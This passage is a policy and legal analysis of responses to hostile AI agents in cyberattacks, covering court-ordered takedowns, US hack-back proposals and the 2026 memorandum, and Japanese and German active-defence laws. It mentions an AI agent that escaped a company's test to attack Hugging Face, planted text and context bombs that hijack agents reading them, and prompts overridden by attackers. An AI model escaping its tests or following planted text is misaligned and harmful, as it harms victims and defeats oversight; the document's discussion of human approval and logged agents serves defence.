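| No-IP seizure (2014) | Seven days from request to order | A judge who heard only Microsoft | 1.8 million customers cut off |
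| PlugX removal (2024–25) | About a year from the earliest recorded contacts to the first warrant | A judge, for each of nine warrants | None known |
| Flax Typhoon (2024) | 14 months after Lumen first described the botnet | A judge | None known |

The operations against PlugX and Flax Typhoon were slow partly because investigators took the time to learn exactly what the malware did, test a command and limit it to the right devices. Oversight mattered too, but the No-IP case shows that a judge's approval adds little accuracy if nobody present knows the facts that count against the plan. The judge in the PlugX case also heard only one side, so the better outcome there was probably due more to testing and a narrow target, one program that contacted one server, than to closer questioning by the judge.

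Providers can cut off an agent fastest, but nobody outside the company reviews their decisions. A customer whose account is closed by mistake has to persuade the company that closed it, and the owner of a stolen account may lose service because of what the thief did with it. These harms are usually small and reversible, so the lack of a judge matters less than it would if a defender were deleting files on somebody's computer.

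No court can stop an agent in the middle of a break-in that takes 90 minutes. Even an emergency order requires evidence, a lawyer and an available judge, and getting one took a week in the No-IP case. The victim has to end the intrusion from inside its own systems, though a provider may help if someone there answers the phone. A cloud host can suspend a rented machine within minutes once it believes the victim's report. This is a strong reason for companies to find out in advance whom to call at the large hosts and model providers, and for those firms to staff their phone lines at weekends.

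Courts can still act against the campaign behind a break-in. Operators reuse servers, domains, proxy accounts and settings across targets, so an order that takes a week can still disrupt many later attacks. This benefit may be shorter-lived against agents, which can set up replacement servers much faster than people can. The FBI kept up with Flax Typhoon's operators for a few hours as they changed servers, but an operator who automated the process might change servers several times in that period.

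The PlugX warrants suggest one way for a court to act faster. Each warrant covered any American computer that contacted a particular server and answered its request, at any hour during the 14 days, rather than a fixed list of computers. Once the judge had approved it, each machine could get its command as soon as it made contact. A judge could approve a similar response to hostile agents in advance if police had gained control of a server from which an operator directed many harnesses. Whenever a harness checked in, the server would tell it to stop.

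The warrant rule would cover harnesses on hijacked computers if the damaged machines were in five or more districts. It would not cover a server that the operator rents, because nobody has damaged it, so police would need a different kind of warrant or the host's help. The method also would not work on a harness that takes its orders from someone typing at the same computer. Police would have to send the command to the harness, which is ordinary software that they can test as the FBI tested PlugX. If they instead sent text for the language model to read, they could not assure a judge that it would have the same effect on every machine.

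## Licensing companies to attack: the 2026 US programme

Providers and courts can disconnect an attacker without breaking into anything, but they rarely act in time to stop an intrusion in progress. Some American politicians therefore want companies to be able to strike back. Congress has considered a legal defence for victims and a government commission for private hackers, but has passed neither. In August 2026 President Trump ordered a third arrangement, in which companies hack foreign criminals as contractors under federal control.

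### The Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act

Tom Graves, a Republican congressman from Georgia, introduced this bill in 2017 and again in 2019. It would have amended the CFAA to let victims do some of what the statute forbids. The law review article *Delegating Hacking Back* notes that the bill never got past committee and argues that existing law leaves American businesses poorly protected against ransomware.

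One part of the bill would have let victims put a beacon, a program that reports back from the thief's machine, in their own files, provided it did not destroy data, impair the machine's essential functions or open a back door. This would have settled the doubts about a stolen customer list that reports its location, but it would not have covered the active mode of Mantis, which opens a back door.

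The more controversial part gave victims of a persistent intrusion a defence to criminal charges if they entered the attacker's computer to find out who was responsible, disrupt the continuing attack, or watch the attacker and improve their own protection. They could not intentionally destroy other people's data, recklessly cause injury or financial loss, threaten public safety, or intentionally break into an intermediary machine. Anyone they harmed could still sue them.

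Before acting, the victim had to tell an FBI-led task force about the breach, the intended target, and how it would preserve evidence and protect intermediaries. It then had to wait for the FBI to acknowledge the notice. The FBI did not have to approve the plan, although the victim could ask for a review. The exemption would have expired after two years unless Congress renewed it.

Under this bill, the clinic software company could have entered the foreign server and stopped the agent if the FBI had answered in time. But the ban on breaking into intermediary machines covered only intentional acts, so a company that wrongly believed the server was the attacker's would not have violated it. The accountants who owned the server would have had to sue the company.

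Critics raised the familiar objections that hacking back can damage uninvolved systems and start a cycle of retaliation. Aspen Digital's *So You Want to Hack Back* sets out both. The notice requirement did little to reduce either danger, because it informed the government of a company's judgement without improving that judgement.

### Letters of marque

A letter of marque was a government licence for a private shipowner to attack and capture a foreign enemy's ships. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to grant such letters. The holders, called privateers, normally had to bring a captured ship before a prize court, which decided whether the capture was lawful.

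In August 2025 David Schweikert, a Republican congressman from Arizona, proposed reviving letters of marque to fight online fraud. His bill, the *Scam Farms Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act of 2025*, would let the President commission private operators to act against members of criminal enterprises involved in cybercrime. In his office's announcement, *Schweikert Introduces Cybercrime Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act* (2025), he described the targets as syndicates "backed by foreign governments". In *America Wants to Hack the Planet* (2025), Uren predicted that the bill would not pass as written but liked the idea of using private hackers in some circumstances.

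In July 2026, Senator Mike Lee of Utah introduced a more detailed version, the *Cyber Letters of Marque and Reprisal Act*. The President would name foreign individuals or groups as "designated cyberthreats" on a public registry. Anyone holding a letter of marque could then use malware and other offensive tools to disrupt the systems of those listed and seize their assets abroad, including cryptocurrency. Holders would have to post a bond, keep a log for five years and avoid knowingly targeting Americans.

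Under Lee's bill, the government could also take up to 15% of what a holder recovers to fund bounties, and an informant without a letter could earn up to 5%. One of the bill's purposes is to return stolen funds to victims, but it does not fix their share of the remainder. In *Lee Bill Authorizes American Hackers to Fight Foreign Cyberattacks* (2026), from the Office of Sen. Mike Lee, the senator talks of "digital privateers" raiding cartels, cybercriminals and foreign adversaries, so the intended targets include states.

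The bill leaves out the prize court. It also bars lawsuits over any act that a letter expressly authorises. A bystander whose servers were hit could argue that the letter covered only the gang's servers, but the outcome would depend on how broadly the President had worded it. A letter holder who lives off seized assets also has a financial reason not to check doubtful targets carefully.

A registry suits known gangs better than hostile AI agents. During the break-in at Hugging Face, for example, nobody could have looked up the attacker, because nobody knew who it was.

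### What the August memorandum sets up

The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), which Trump signed on 12 August, creates a programme for "Participating Companies", private American companies that the government has vetted and accepted. To qualify, companies must show technical skill, a record of successful cyber operations, secure premises and reliable staff. The rules must leave room for small specialist firms as well as large ones. The document does not mention letters of marque or prize money.

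The National Coordination Center, part of the government's Homeland Security Task Force, runs the programme. It has two executive directors. The Attorney General chooses one from the Justice Department, and the Secretary of Homeland Security chooses the other from that department. Each company signs a contract with one of the two departments. Under the memorandum, an operation would go through these steps:

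1. A victim, or a federal, state or local agency, gives a participating company information about a foreign criminal group. The company must disclose its agreements with these sources.
2. The company proposes an operation on a standard form.
3. Officials check that it would not disrupt the work of law enforcement, the military, the intelligence agencies or the State and Treasury Departments.
4. The Justice Department reviews any operation that targets an American or raises constitutional or international obligations, and the operation waits for whatever court approval it needs.
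5. The directors review the plan and, if they approve it, give the company written approval and direction.
6. The company carries out the plan under federal supervision and reports what it did.

A company can carry out two kinds of operation. In a "Cyber Surveillance Operation", it secretly enters a system to collect information. In a "Cyber Effects Operation", it causes the "manipulation, disruption, denial, degradation, or destruction" of systems, networks or the information on them, for example by shutting down an attacker's server, erasing its disk or quietly altering its files.

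The directors may not approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or that would amount to a use of force or armed attack under international law. This limit is meaningful, but it depends on what the planners know. If they haven't found out that a hijacked server supports a hospital's ventilators, an operation against it might seem unlikely to injure anyone.

A company that finds it has exceeded its approval, for instance by hitting an American's computer, must stop, limit the damage and tell the center immediately. All three of the memorandum's examples of such mistakes involve Americans or computers in the United States. Foreign bystanders have to rely on a general requirement that operations target only criminal groups.

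The departments may require a bond or escrow of at least $1 million, which the company forfeits if it breaks its contract. The memorandum does not set this money aside for people whose computers the company damages by mistake, and it states that it creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

| | Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act | Cyber Letters of Marque and Reprisal Act | August 2026 memorandum |
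|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the target | The victim | The President, through a public registry | Federal officials, from companies' proposals |
| Check before each operation | Notice to the FBI | None beyond the letter's terms | Written federal approval |
| Payment | None | A share of recovered assets | Not settled |
| Lawsuits by bystanders | Allowed | Barred for expressly authorised acts | No special protection for the company |

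### How federal control is meant to satisfy the CFAA

A presidential memorandum cannot change a criminal statute, as Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, pointed out in a discussion summarised in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Inside the Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026). The programme therefore depends on the CFAA's existing exemption for lawfully authorised investigative, protective or intelligence activity by law enforcement and intelligence agencies.

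The memorandum's wording follows that exemption closely. It describes the companies' work as part of "lawful investigatory, protective, or intelligence operations" by federal law enforcement, done only on the government's behalf and under its supervision. The argument is that if the activity belongs to the agency, it does not matter that a contractor carries it out.

The argument is plausible because agencies already use contractors for much of their work. But ComplexDiscovery notes that the exemption does not explicitly mention private parties and that no prosecution or lawsuit has tested it. The words "lawfully authorised" raise another doubt, because the exemption protects only an agency that already has legal power to act. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, in *Expanding Cyber Capabilities Against Transnational Crime*, asks which powers the two departments will rely on, especially outside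 a normal criminal investigation. CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* adds that the government has traditionally run offensive cyber operations under military or intelligence law.

Bailey thinks a company is protected only if it follows the government's directions and uses no discretion of its own. But the stronger a company's claim to be the government's agent, the more of the government's constraints it is likely to take on. This is a problem for companies that already defend large networks. Some laws let a private provider monitor its systems to protect itself, and Bailey warns that a provider may lose those powers when it acts for the government. The Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches, may also apply to the provider.

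Even a watertight CFAA exemption would leave companies with other risks. According to Crowell & Moring's *License to Hack?*, the memorandum does not shield them from civil claims for collateral damage. It also does not specify what they might have to disclose if an operation leads to a trial and defendants ask how the government obtained its evidence. Bailey adds that the US government cannot protect a company from other countries' laws.

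### The presumption about foreign groups

Companies may act only against foreign criminal groups, which the memorandum defines to exclude any group that is "an institutional part of a foreign government" or works wholly under a government's direction. Officials must assume that neither exclusion applies unless "clear intelligence" shows otherwise.

This presumption lets officials approve an attack when they know nothing about a group's ties to a government, so the burden of proof falls on those who urge caution. The word "wholly" widens the range of targets further, because a gang that sometimes takes orders from an intelligence service and sometimes steals for itself still qualifies as a target. CSIS describes the memorandum as forbidding action against state-associated groups, but the definition is narrower than that. *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance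 and Disruption Operations* (Chertoff 2026, with Aaron Cooper) suggests that the presumption may even signal a priority on groups that work as proxies for states.

Russia is the obvious test for the programme because its criminal and state hackers can overlap. Defense One's *The Russian hurdle in Trump's new offensive cyber program* (2026) reports that in 2017 the Justice Department charged two officers of the FSB, Russia's security service, with directing criminal hackers who broke into Yahoo. One of those hackers was also breaking into computers for personal profit. The Treasury Department says that Maksim Yakubets, the alleged leader of the Evil Corp crime group, worked for the FSB while the group stole money. CSIS notes that North Korean state hackers also commit ordinary cybercrime, and that some Chinese state hackers do so on the side.

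Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, sees an advantage in Moscow's unacknowledged ties to criminal gangs. If the United States hits a gang that Moscow protects, Moscow must either accept the damage or admit the relationship. This works only if the target is a gang, and Daniel warns that the consequences could be much more serious if a company accidentally struck Russian intelligence officers.

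Justin Sherman, who runs a Washington research firm, favours more action against Russian hackers but expects companies with an incomplete picture to get some targets wrong. The chance of a mistake also grows with the number of operations. If officials independently misjudged one group in twenty, the chance of at least one mistake in twenty operations would be about 64%. Most mistakes would not start a crisis, but a programme meant to run many operations needs a much lower error rate than one that runs two a year.

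AI agents make it even harder to distinguish criminals from state-aligned groups. Criminals and a group aligned with the Chinese state have both used ARTEX, so an investigator can learn very little from the tool about which of them is behind an attack. Companies also have less intelligence than the government, which can share only part of what it knows.

### Procedures, pay and protection by December 2026

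The directors had 60 days to write the programme's operating procedures, which put the deadline at 11 October. Neither department appears to have published them. They may have been written but kept secret, because the procedures for planning operations and choosing targets have to follow a classified annex. No company can lawfully start until they are in place, because the memorandum forbids approving any operation that does not comply with them.

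Four days after the deadline, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* that the administration was filling the leadership posts but had not resolved how to pay or protect companies. The directors' first status report is due in early February 2027. It will go to the President's homeland security adviser and the national cyber director, not to Congress or the public.

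Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, who heads the second of those offices, told reporters in March that the administration was not talking about companies running offensive campaigns. By September he was defending the programme, arguing that letting businesses help deter cybercrime would benefit all Americans, as Geller (2026) reported in *National cyber director defends private-sector hacking program, urges focus on security basics*. In November he was leaving the government after clashing with other officials over AI security, according to Geller (2026) in *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross leaving the government*.

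Which companies volunteer may depend on pay. Hardy (2026), in *Missed the Marque*, sees no apparent financial incentive in the memorandum, and notes that it does not define the breaches for which a company would forfeit its bond. The companies might earn money from private clients, because the memorandum lets them sign commercial agreements with businesses that supply threat information. But this would bring back part of the problem with privateers, since a firm whose clients want revenge has a reason to propose operations that a disinterested investigator would drop.

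Large companies have the most to lose. In *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble*, Bailey (2026) doubts that executives of firms able to act at scale will accept undefined legal and operational risks. Jen Ellis, another participant in the institute's discussion, thought that these firms might subcontract to smaller ones instead, if the rules allow it. The work would then go to companies with less to lose and probably less experience of avoiding mistakes.

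CSIS proposes that the government give companies a list of permitted targets and the intelligence behind it, and that Congress grant participants blanket legal protection and review it after a year. The Justice Department and FBI would prepare to protect employees from retaliation by cartels, which the administration also counts as transnational criminal organisations. The list is the most useful proposal because it would let the agencies that have the evidence judge whether a target has state ties. Blanket protection is harder to defend because bystanders would lose their only route to compensation unless Congress also created a fund for them.

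### The argument over speed and capacity

The administration justifies the programme mainly by the scale of cybercrime. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime*, American consumers reported losing more than $20.8 billion to cyber-enabled crime in 2025. Uren, whom Hardy quotes, adds that the FBI can pursue only the most important groups, while the National Security Agency and the military's Cyber Command have other priorities. Companies could fill the gap. Uren considers the memorandum "unexpectedly measured".

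The programme may not fill the gap quickly. Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology argues that the design can offer speed or coordination but not both. Companies that act freely may ruin an investigation just before an indictment, but checking every plan with half a dozen agencies uses up the time that companies were supposed to save. Jason Kikta, an executive at the software company Automox, calls the programme "all flash, no bang" and finds it farcical to suggest that private companies identify attackers better than the NSA does.

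Leiserson's objection is the stronger of the two. Kikta is right about the NSA, but the programme needs companies to see things that officials miss, as Google and Anthropic do on their own platforms, and to do work that officials have no staff for. They can do both without being better than spies at attribution. The delay, however, comes from federal approval of each operation, which is supposed to make the programme lawful. Officials could shorten it by hiring more reviewers or approving narrow types of operation in bulk, but they can't remove it.

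CSIS recommends starting with a pilot, such as seizing criminals' cryptocurrency wallets. That is sensible because a wrongly seized wallet can be returned, while a wrongly erased server may be impossible to restore. Chris Painter, a former State Department cyber coordinator, also thinks the programme might work with very robust oversight, but sees a great chance that it will go wrong. Companies would "paint the target on themselves", in Painter's words, and could face Russian retaliation if their role became public.

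### Hostile AI agents as targets

The memorandum does not mention AI. The closest it comes is an instruction to use automation to streamline parts of the programme. The memorandum's definitions depend on who the target is and what the operation does, so they do not exclude AI systems.

Breaking into a foreign gang's server to stop its agent would therefore count as an effects operation, as would altering the agent's notes or replacing its model with a corrupted copy. A company that only plants a decoy or a context bomb on its own network needs no federal approval, because the memorandum does not restrict lawful defensive measures.

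The rules fit some hostile agents badly. Only a "group" can be a target, but AI agents let one person do work that used to take a team, and it is unclear whether a lone operator running hundreds of agents is a group. An agent that has escaped from a company's test is not part of a criminal group. If the programme had existed in July, it would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI is an American company and had no criminal purpose. Officials would not have known this at the time, and the presumption would not have prevented the mistake, since it concerns a group's ties to a state, not whether the group is foreign or criminal.

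Planted commands are also hard to approve because officials review operations against named targets, while a command in a decoy acts on any agent that reads it. Officials could reasonably approve a command that checks which machine it is on and acts only if that machine is the approved target, but they would have no good basis for approving one that erases any disk it reaches.

The approval process is far too slow to stop a 90-minute attack. Like court orders, it works better against long campaigns than against single break-ins.

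### Limits on AI-run counterattacks

A participating company may want to use its own agent, since a person could not keep up with hundreds of hostile ones. The memorandum requires the directors to approve each plan, but its public text does not require a person to approve each command. An agent could therefore make thousands of decisions under one approved plan.

This fits poorly with the legal theory behind the programme. If Bailey is right that companies are protected only while they follow directions, a company could lose that protection when its agent improvises. The safest approach would be to give the agent little room to choose, but that would remove much of the reason for using it.

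The memorandum's general duties and earlier operations suggest some practical limits, most of which would also apply to an agent that a government ran itself.

**Software should enforce the target list.** The directors' approval should list the machines the agent may touch, and the harness should refuse connections to any others, even if the model attempts them. An instruction in the prompt to stay within the plan is not enough, because a persistent attacker can get a model to ignore it. The list also needs an expiry date, because addresses are reassigned to new owners.

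**An agent can investigate, but a person should approve any damage.** An agent can read logs and compare servers quickly, and a mistake in this work does little harm on an approved machine. Before the agent deletes or disables anything, a person should see what the machine does and who else uses it. That person must also have time to check each request and refuse it if necessary, which is not possible at 300 requests an hour.

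For the final step, an agent could choose when to send a command that people have already tested, like the one the FBI used against PlugX, but it should not write a new command for each server.

Licensed companies should prefer effects that can be undone. Suspending a program or blocking its connections stops an agent about as well as erasing the disk, and it preserves the evidence. If the server turns out to belong to an uninvolved business, such as a dental practice, the owner can have it back the same day.

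**The target is likely to plant text to mislead the agent.** A counterattacking agent reads files that a criminal wrote, so it is vulnerable to the kind of attack Mantis used to take over other agents. A gang could plant a note giving a false address for its command server, one that belongs to a rival gang or a government. The agent should therefore run on an isolated machine, carry no credentials worth stealing, and be unable to add targets to its own list. If it finds a new server, it should send the evidence to a person and wait for a new approval.

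The memorandum already requires a company to stop if it discovers that it has hit an American system. When an agent performs several operations a second, the software has to detect this. It could halt the agent automatically whenever the agent meets an American address, medical equipment or signs of a government network. It could also halt the agent after a set time, so that it does not keep running if it loses contact with its supervisors.

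**The company should not be able to edit its agent's log.** Lee's bill would make holders keep records for five years, and the memorandum requires regular reports. A complete record of what an agent reads and does should go to the supervising department in real time. Defense One notes that the public memorandum does not explain who would be responsible if a contractor followed an approved plan based on faulty intelligence. A full log could at least show whether the fault lay in the intelligence, the plan or the agent's choices.

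These limits would make a counterattacking agent slower and less inventive than the one it is chasing. But a few hours' delay for a person to check the target matters little when the targets are servers that an operator has used for weeks.

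## Japan's active cyber defence law and the rules between states

The United States wants contractors to help hack criminals, but Japan has kept that power for the state. Since 1 October 2026, the police and Japan's military, the Self-Defence Forces, have been allowed to break into a server that an attack comes from and disable it. Companies are not allowed to do this, even when they are the victims.

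A server targeted under the law will usually be abroad, so an operation can be legal in Japan and still violate another country's rights. *Japan Adopts Proactive Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026), by the security company Recorded Future, reports that 99.4% of the attack traffic Japanese agencies observed came from foreign addresses.

### What Japanese officers may do to a server

Japan's parliament, the Diet, passed two Acts on 16 May 2025. Act No. 42 requires operators of critical infrastructure to report attacks, lets the government analyse communications data, and creates an independent oversight commission. Act No. 43 amends older laws so that police and the military can enter and neutralise attacking computers.

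The police power to neutralise servers is in the Police Duties Execution Act, which also lets officers disarm someone with a knife or enter a house after hearing a scream. The software engineer Jxck (2026) explains in *「能動的サイバー防御」と「サイバー対処能力強化法」は何であって・何でないか* that neutralising a server belongs to the same legal category, "immediate enforcement". Officers therefore need no warrant and do not have to ask the owner first. The comparison is imperfect because an officer at the door can hear the scream, while one entering a foreign server relies on logs and may know little about who else uses the machine.

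The amended Act lets specially trained officers order the administrator of a server used in an attack to stop the attack, or stop it themselves over the network. They can halt or delete the attacking program, but may use only measures ordinarily necessary to prevent the harm, so it would be hard to justify wiping the whole machine. Newtalk's *日本擬擴大自衛隊職權 平時也能用AI防基礎設施網攻* (2026), relaying a report by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, adds that the threat must be serious and urgent and that officers must have no other way to deal with it.

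Police normally need the oversight commission's approval before they act. If they have no good reason to think the target computer is in Japan, only officers of the National Police Agency may act, and the agency must first consult the foreign minister. In an emergency, police may act without the commission's approval and notify it afterwards. The commission can then criticise the operation and recommend changes, but it cannot restore files the police have deleted.

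An AI agent that breaks in within 90 minutes will often create such an emergency. If police come to treat every attack by an agent as urgent, they will rarely seek prior approval. The commission could prevent this by approving narrow types of operation in advance, such as suspending a particular program wherever police find it. American judges gave this kind of approval for operations against PlugX.

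The Self-Defence Forces have a separate power, the "communications protection measure", for highly organised attacks that appear to have a foreign government behind them. Its use requires an order from the prime minister. 日本時事新聞's *国民民主・玉木代表、能動的サイバー防御の法改正を提起 攻撃型AIに備える「2.0」* (2026) notes that the order needs a cabinet decision but not the Diet's approval. The military then acts jointly with the police. According to Jxck, the police handle most other cases, even when the server is abroad.

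### What is in force, and whether anyone has used it

The powers to neutralise servers and the reporting duties took effect on 1 October, but the provisions on communications data do not have to start until 23 November 2027. Japan may therefore be able to disable attackers' servers for nearly 14 months before it can collect the data that the government intended to help find them. Police can still use victims' logs, foreign intelligence and companies' reports. These may be enough to trace one attack, but they give a less complete view of who else relies on the same server.

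The first public test of the law came within weeks. GMO Internet Group rents out servers on which customers run automated currency trading. Stan (2026), in *GMO asks Japan for active cyber defence after hack*, reports that intruders may have reached up to 26,739 of those servers and that on 21 October customers began noticing trades they had not made. The attackers demanded money and threatened to place more orders through accounts at over 70 brokers. On 24 October, GMO refused to pay and asked the state to trace, block and neutralise the attackers' systems. GMO said this would be the first use of the new powers.

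GMO is not one of the infrastructure operators the law designates, and some critics asked whether taxpayers should rescue it. Jxck thinks this misses the point, because victims have no right to request an operation, just as a burglary victim cannot order a search of the suspect's house. Victims report the crime, and the police decide what to do. This prevents a company from choosing the target out of anger or commercial interest.

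The government does not appear to have announced any neutralisation by early December 2026. This is weak evidence that none has happened, since Jxck says the authorities do not make such operations public. On 26 October, Prime Minister Takaichi said only that neutralisation was among the government's options. The commission must report to the Diet every year, so the public may eventually learn how many operations it has approved, but probably not their targets.

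On 27 October Yuichiro Tamaki, leader of the opposition Democratic Party for the People, said that Japan's rules might be out of date because their drafters had not foreseen both attackers and defenders using AI. Tamaki also admitted ignoring frontier AI when drafting the party's own bill. Because attackers use models without guardrails, Tamaki argued, the law should let Japanese defenders use unrestricted models under set conditions. That would have helped Hugging Face's investigators, but defenders would still need to find out whose server they were about to disable.

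The government's own review is mainly about information. On 6 November Takaichi ordered ministers to study an amendment that would let the National Cybersecurity Office monitor suspicious traffic to private companies as well as government bodies, according to *高市首相、能動的サイバー防御の法改正を指示 民間企業への不審な通信も政府が監視・分析へ?* (小島, 2026). The same day, the government adopted an emergency package that includes teams to warn and assist victims. Newtalk reports that the government also wants the military to use AI to search companies' systems for intruders, with the company's consent and an independent body's approval, and to speed up decisions about attacks. A system that recommends targets could save the police time, but it would also make the commission's check more important, because officers may trust its recommendations too readily.

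Private companies remain subject to ordinary criminal law. Japan did not amend its law against unauthorised access, so a company that breaks into an attacker's server still commits an offence. A planted command that harms the operator's machine might also fall under the Penal Code's computer virus offence, which covers programs that make a computer act against its user's intentions. That offence applies only to people without a legitimate reason, so a defender could argue that it had one. A fake password or a context bomb carries much less legal risk.

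### How Germany's plans differ

Germany is moving in the same direction but would give judges a larger role. On 27 May 2026, LaPresse's *Germany approves plan to combat cyberattacks granting greater powers to the police* (2026) reported that the cabinet had approved a bill on "active defence". According to Digital Watch's *Germany approves draft law expanding cyber defense powers for federal authorities*, the bill would expand the powers of the national cybersecurity agency (BSI), the national criminal police (BKA) and the Federal Police. They could disrupt attackers' systems inside and outside Germany. According to *Active cyber defence for Germany* (2026), they could also ban the operation of risky systems, redirect internet traffic, and read, delete or alter data.

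An earlier ministry draft required a judge's order for such actions, osna.fm reported. In urgent cases, officials could obtain the order up to three days after acting, and they did not have to inform the people affected. A judge is more clearly independent of the police than a commission that works with them every week, although the commission will probably learn more about servers. Neither hears from the server's owner. The No-IP seizure showed the harm this can cause, and owners who aren't told cannot complain afterwards.

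On 12 August, the German cabinet approved a separate bill on the spy services, according to Reuters' *German cabinet approves plan to grant more powers to spy services* (2026). The Record reports that the president of the foreign intelligence service would have to declare formally that a named foreign power posed a persistent and systematic threat before the service could disrupt an opponent. This requirement suits a campaign by a known state, but not one by a criminal group or by an agent whose operator nobody has identified. In August, DW expected the reform to apply from early 2027.

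Neither bill lets a victim strike back. Officials may order companies to switch off a dangerous system or redirect traffic, but it remains a crime for a company to enter someone else's computer and change data. The Berlin think tank interface objects that the draft police bill adds overlapping powers without fixing known weaknesses in how Germany divides its cybersecurity work. One agency could unknowingly disable a server that another is secretly watching.

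Germany's interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, has promised to "disrupt and destroy the attackers' infrastructure", according to The Star's *Germany plans 'active cyberdefence' as online attacks rise* (2026). That infrastructure often belongs to somebody else and is in another country, which may object to German officers deleting files there.

### Does entering a foreign server violate sovereignty?

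Sovereignty is a state's authority over its own territory, including the computers on it. Nearly all governments accept the principle, but they disagree about whether it is itself a binding rule that a cyber operation can break or only the basis for narrower rules.

Britain takes the narrower view. In 2018 Jeremy Wright, then attorney general, said he was not persuaded that a specific rule on sovereignty applied to cyber operations, beyond the ban on intervention. Intervention means coercing another state in matters that are its own to decide, such as elections or economic policy. Stopping a criminal's program on a rented server hardly ever coerces the host government, so on the British view it would usually not break any international rule.

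Most governments that have published a detailed position treat sovereignty as a binding rule, but they disagree about which intrusions violate it. France said in 2019 that any unauthorised entry by a state into French systems may violate its sovereignty. The African Union's 2024 common position is stricter, since it treats unauthorised access as unlawful however slight the effect. Germany said in 2021 that minor functional effects below a certain threshold do not by themselves violate territorial sovereignty. In its position of the same year, Japan accepts the rule and says that damaging or disabling critical infrastructure may violate it, but largely leaves open whether lesser intrusions do.

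The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), which international lawyers wrote at the invitation of NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia, takes the majority view. It is not binding, but governments often use it as a starting point. The lawyers agreed that an operation violates sovereignty if it causes physical damage or leaves equipment needing repair, but they could not agree about lesser effects, such as deleting data or slowing a computer down.

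They also recognised that a state can commit a violation without causing damage, by carrying out functions that belong only to the territorial state. Their example is police who take over a botnet's control servers in another country, without its consent, to gather evidence for a prosecution. This is close to what the Japanese and German laws are meant to allow. An officer who only suspends a hostile agent isn't gathering evidence, but is still exercising police power on foreign soil. Using police instead of soldiers may look milder at home, but it may therefore make the operation harder to justify abroad.

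Governments act on computers in other countries anyway. The FBI took control of Flax Typhoon's servers and sent commands to infected devices around the world, and few states have publicly protested against operations of that kind. The others may have stayed silent because they accept such operations, but they may also not have known about them or have been glad to be rid of the malware, so their silence is weak evidence of a legal rule.

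### When a breach can be justified

A state that violates another's sovereignty may have a legal justification. The main justifications are in the articles on state responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but courts apply many of them as customary law, the rules that states follow because they accept them as binding.

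A government that consents to an operation on its territory has no legal complaint about it, as long as the operation stays within what the government agreed to. The consent must come from someone who can speak for the state. A hosting company cannot give it, though the company may shut down its own customer's server.

A countermeasure is a normally unlawful act that a state uses to make another state stop its own unlawful conduct. If another state's intelligence service attacked Japanese power stations, Japan could disable the service's servers in that state, provided the response was proportionate, its effects were reversible as far as possible, and it ended when the attack did. Japan would normally have to call on the other state to stop first, but in urgent cases the articles on state responsibility allow it to act without giving notice of the countermeasure itself.

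Countermeasures can be used only against states because they enforce duties that one state owes another, and a criminal group has no such duties. If Japan disables a criminal group's server, it infringes the rights of the country where the server is located, which may have done nothing wrong. The same problem arises if one state attacks from a server in another, because a countermeasure against the attacking state does not excuse Japan's infringement of the host state's rights.

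A group's conduct counts as a state's if the group acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that even heavy funding, training and arming of rebels did not make their conduct that of the United States. For that, the United States would have needed effective control of the operations in question. A government that merely tolerates a ransomware gang is therefore not responsible for each attack. Under the same test, the United States is responsible if an American company hacks a server on federal instructions.

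**Necessity** is the ground that can apply to criminals, because the danger may come from anyone and the state does not have to prove who is behind it. Under article 25, a state may plead necessity if its act is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril and does not seriously harm an essential interest of the state it affects. A government panel whose recommendations in November 2024 shaped Japan's law expected necessity to be easier to rely on in practice than countermeasures.

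A plea of necessity is still hard to win. The International Law Commission's commentary rules it out whenever a lawful alternative exists, even a costlier or less convenient one. In the *Gabčíkovo–Nagymaros* case (1997), Hungary pleaded necessity for abandoning a dam project on the Danube, and the International Court of Justice rejected the plea because the dangers were uncertain and Hungary had other ways to deal with them. The state must also be protecting an essential interest, which almost certainly excludes one company's sales records. The Dutch government has said that electricity, water and banking certainly qualify.

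### The duty to stop attacks from one's own territory

A host government may become responsible if it knowingly lets an attack continue. The *Corfu Channel* case (1949) arose after two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. The International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because it must have known about the minefield and gave no warning. The court said every state has a duty not to knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights.

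The Tallinn Manual applies this duty, which lawyers call due diligence, to computers. A state that learns of a seriously harmful operation from its territory must take reasonable steps to stop it. In the manual's view, the state does not have to monitor its networks for such operations. Japan, Germany and France accept the duty as law. Britain said in 2021 that there was not yet enough state practice to establish a specific rule for cyberspace. A UN group of governmental experts lists a similar commitment among its voluntary norms.

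Japan pointed out in its 2021 position that a victim may be able to hold a state responsible for failing to stop an attack even without proof that the state carried it out. The wrong is then the failure to act, so any countermeasures must be in proportion to that failure and aim to end it.

### A rented server in a country that knows nothing

Suppose a criminal group rents a server in a third country. An AI agent running there is encrypting records at several Japanese hospitals, and neither the hosting company nor the country's government has noticed. Japan's police have traced the attack to the server but do not know who the group is.

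The police should first tell the hospitals to cut the connection and ask the hosting company to suspend the machine. If the company does so voluntarily, under its own terms of service, there is no sovereignty problem. At the same time, Japan should call the host government, which may then consent or help. Countries that have joined the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, as Japan has, must keep a contact point open around the clock. Until the host government knows about the machine, it has breached no duty, so Japan has no ground for a countermeasure against it.

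If nobody answers, Japan must decide how far to go. On the British view, it could suspend the agent without breaching international law. On the German view, a brief suspension might fall below the threshold for a violation, although the objection to foreign police work would remain. If the host shares the French or African view, entering the server could be a violation even if the officers change nothing. Japan cannot expect the host to accept the view that suits Japan, so a careful government would make sure it could also plead necessity.

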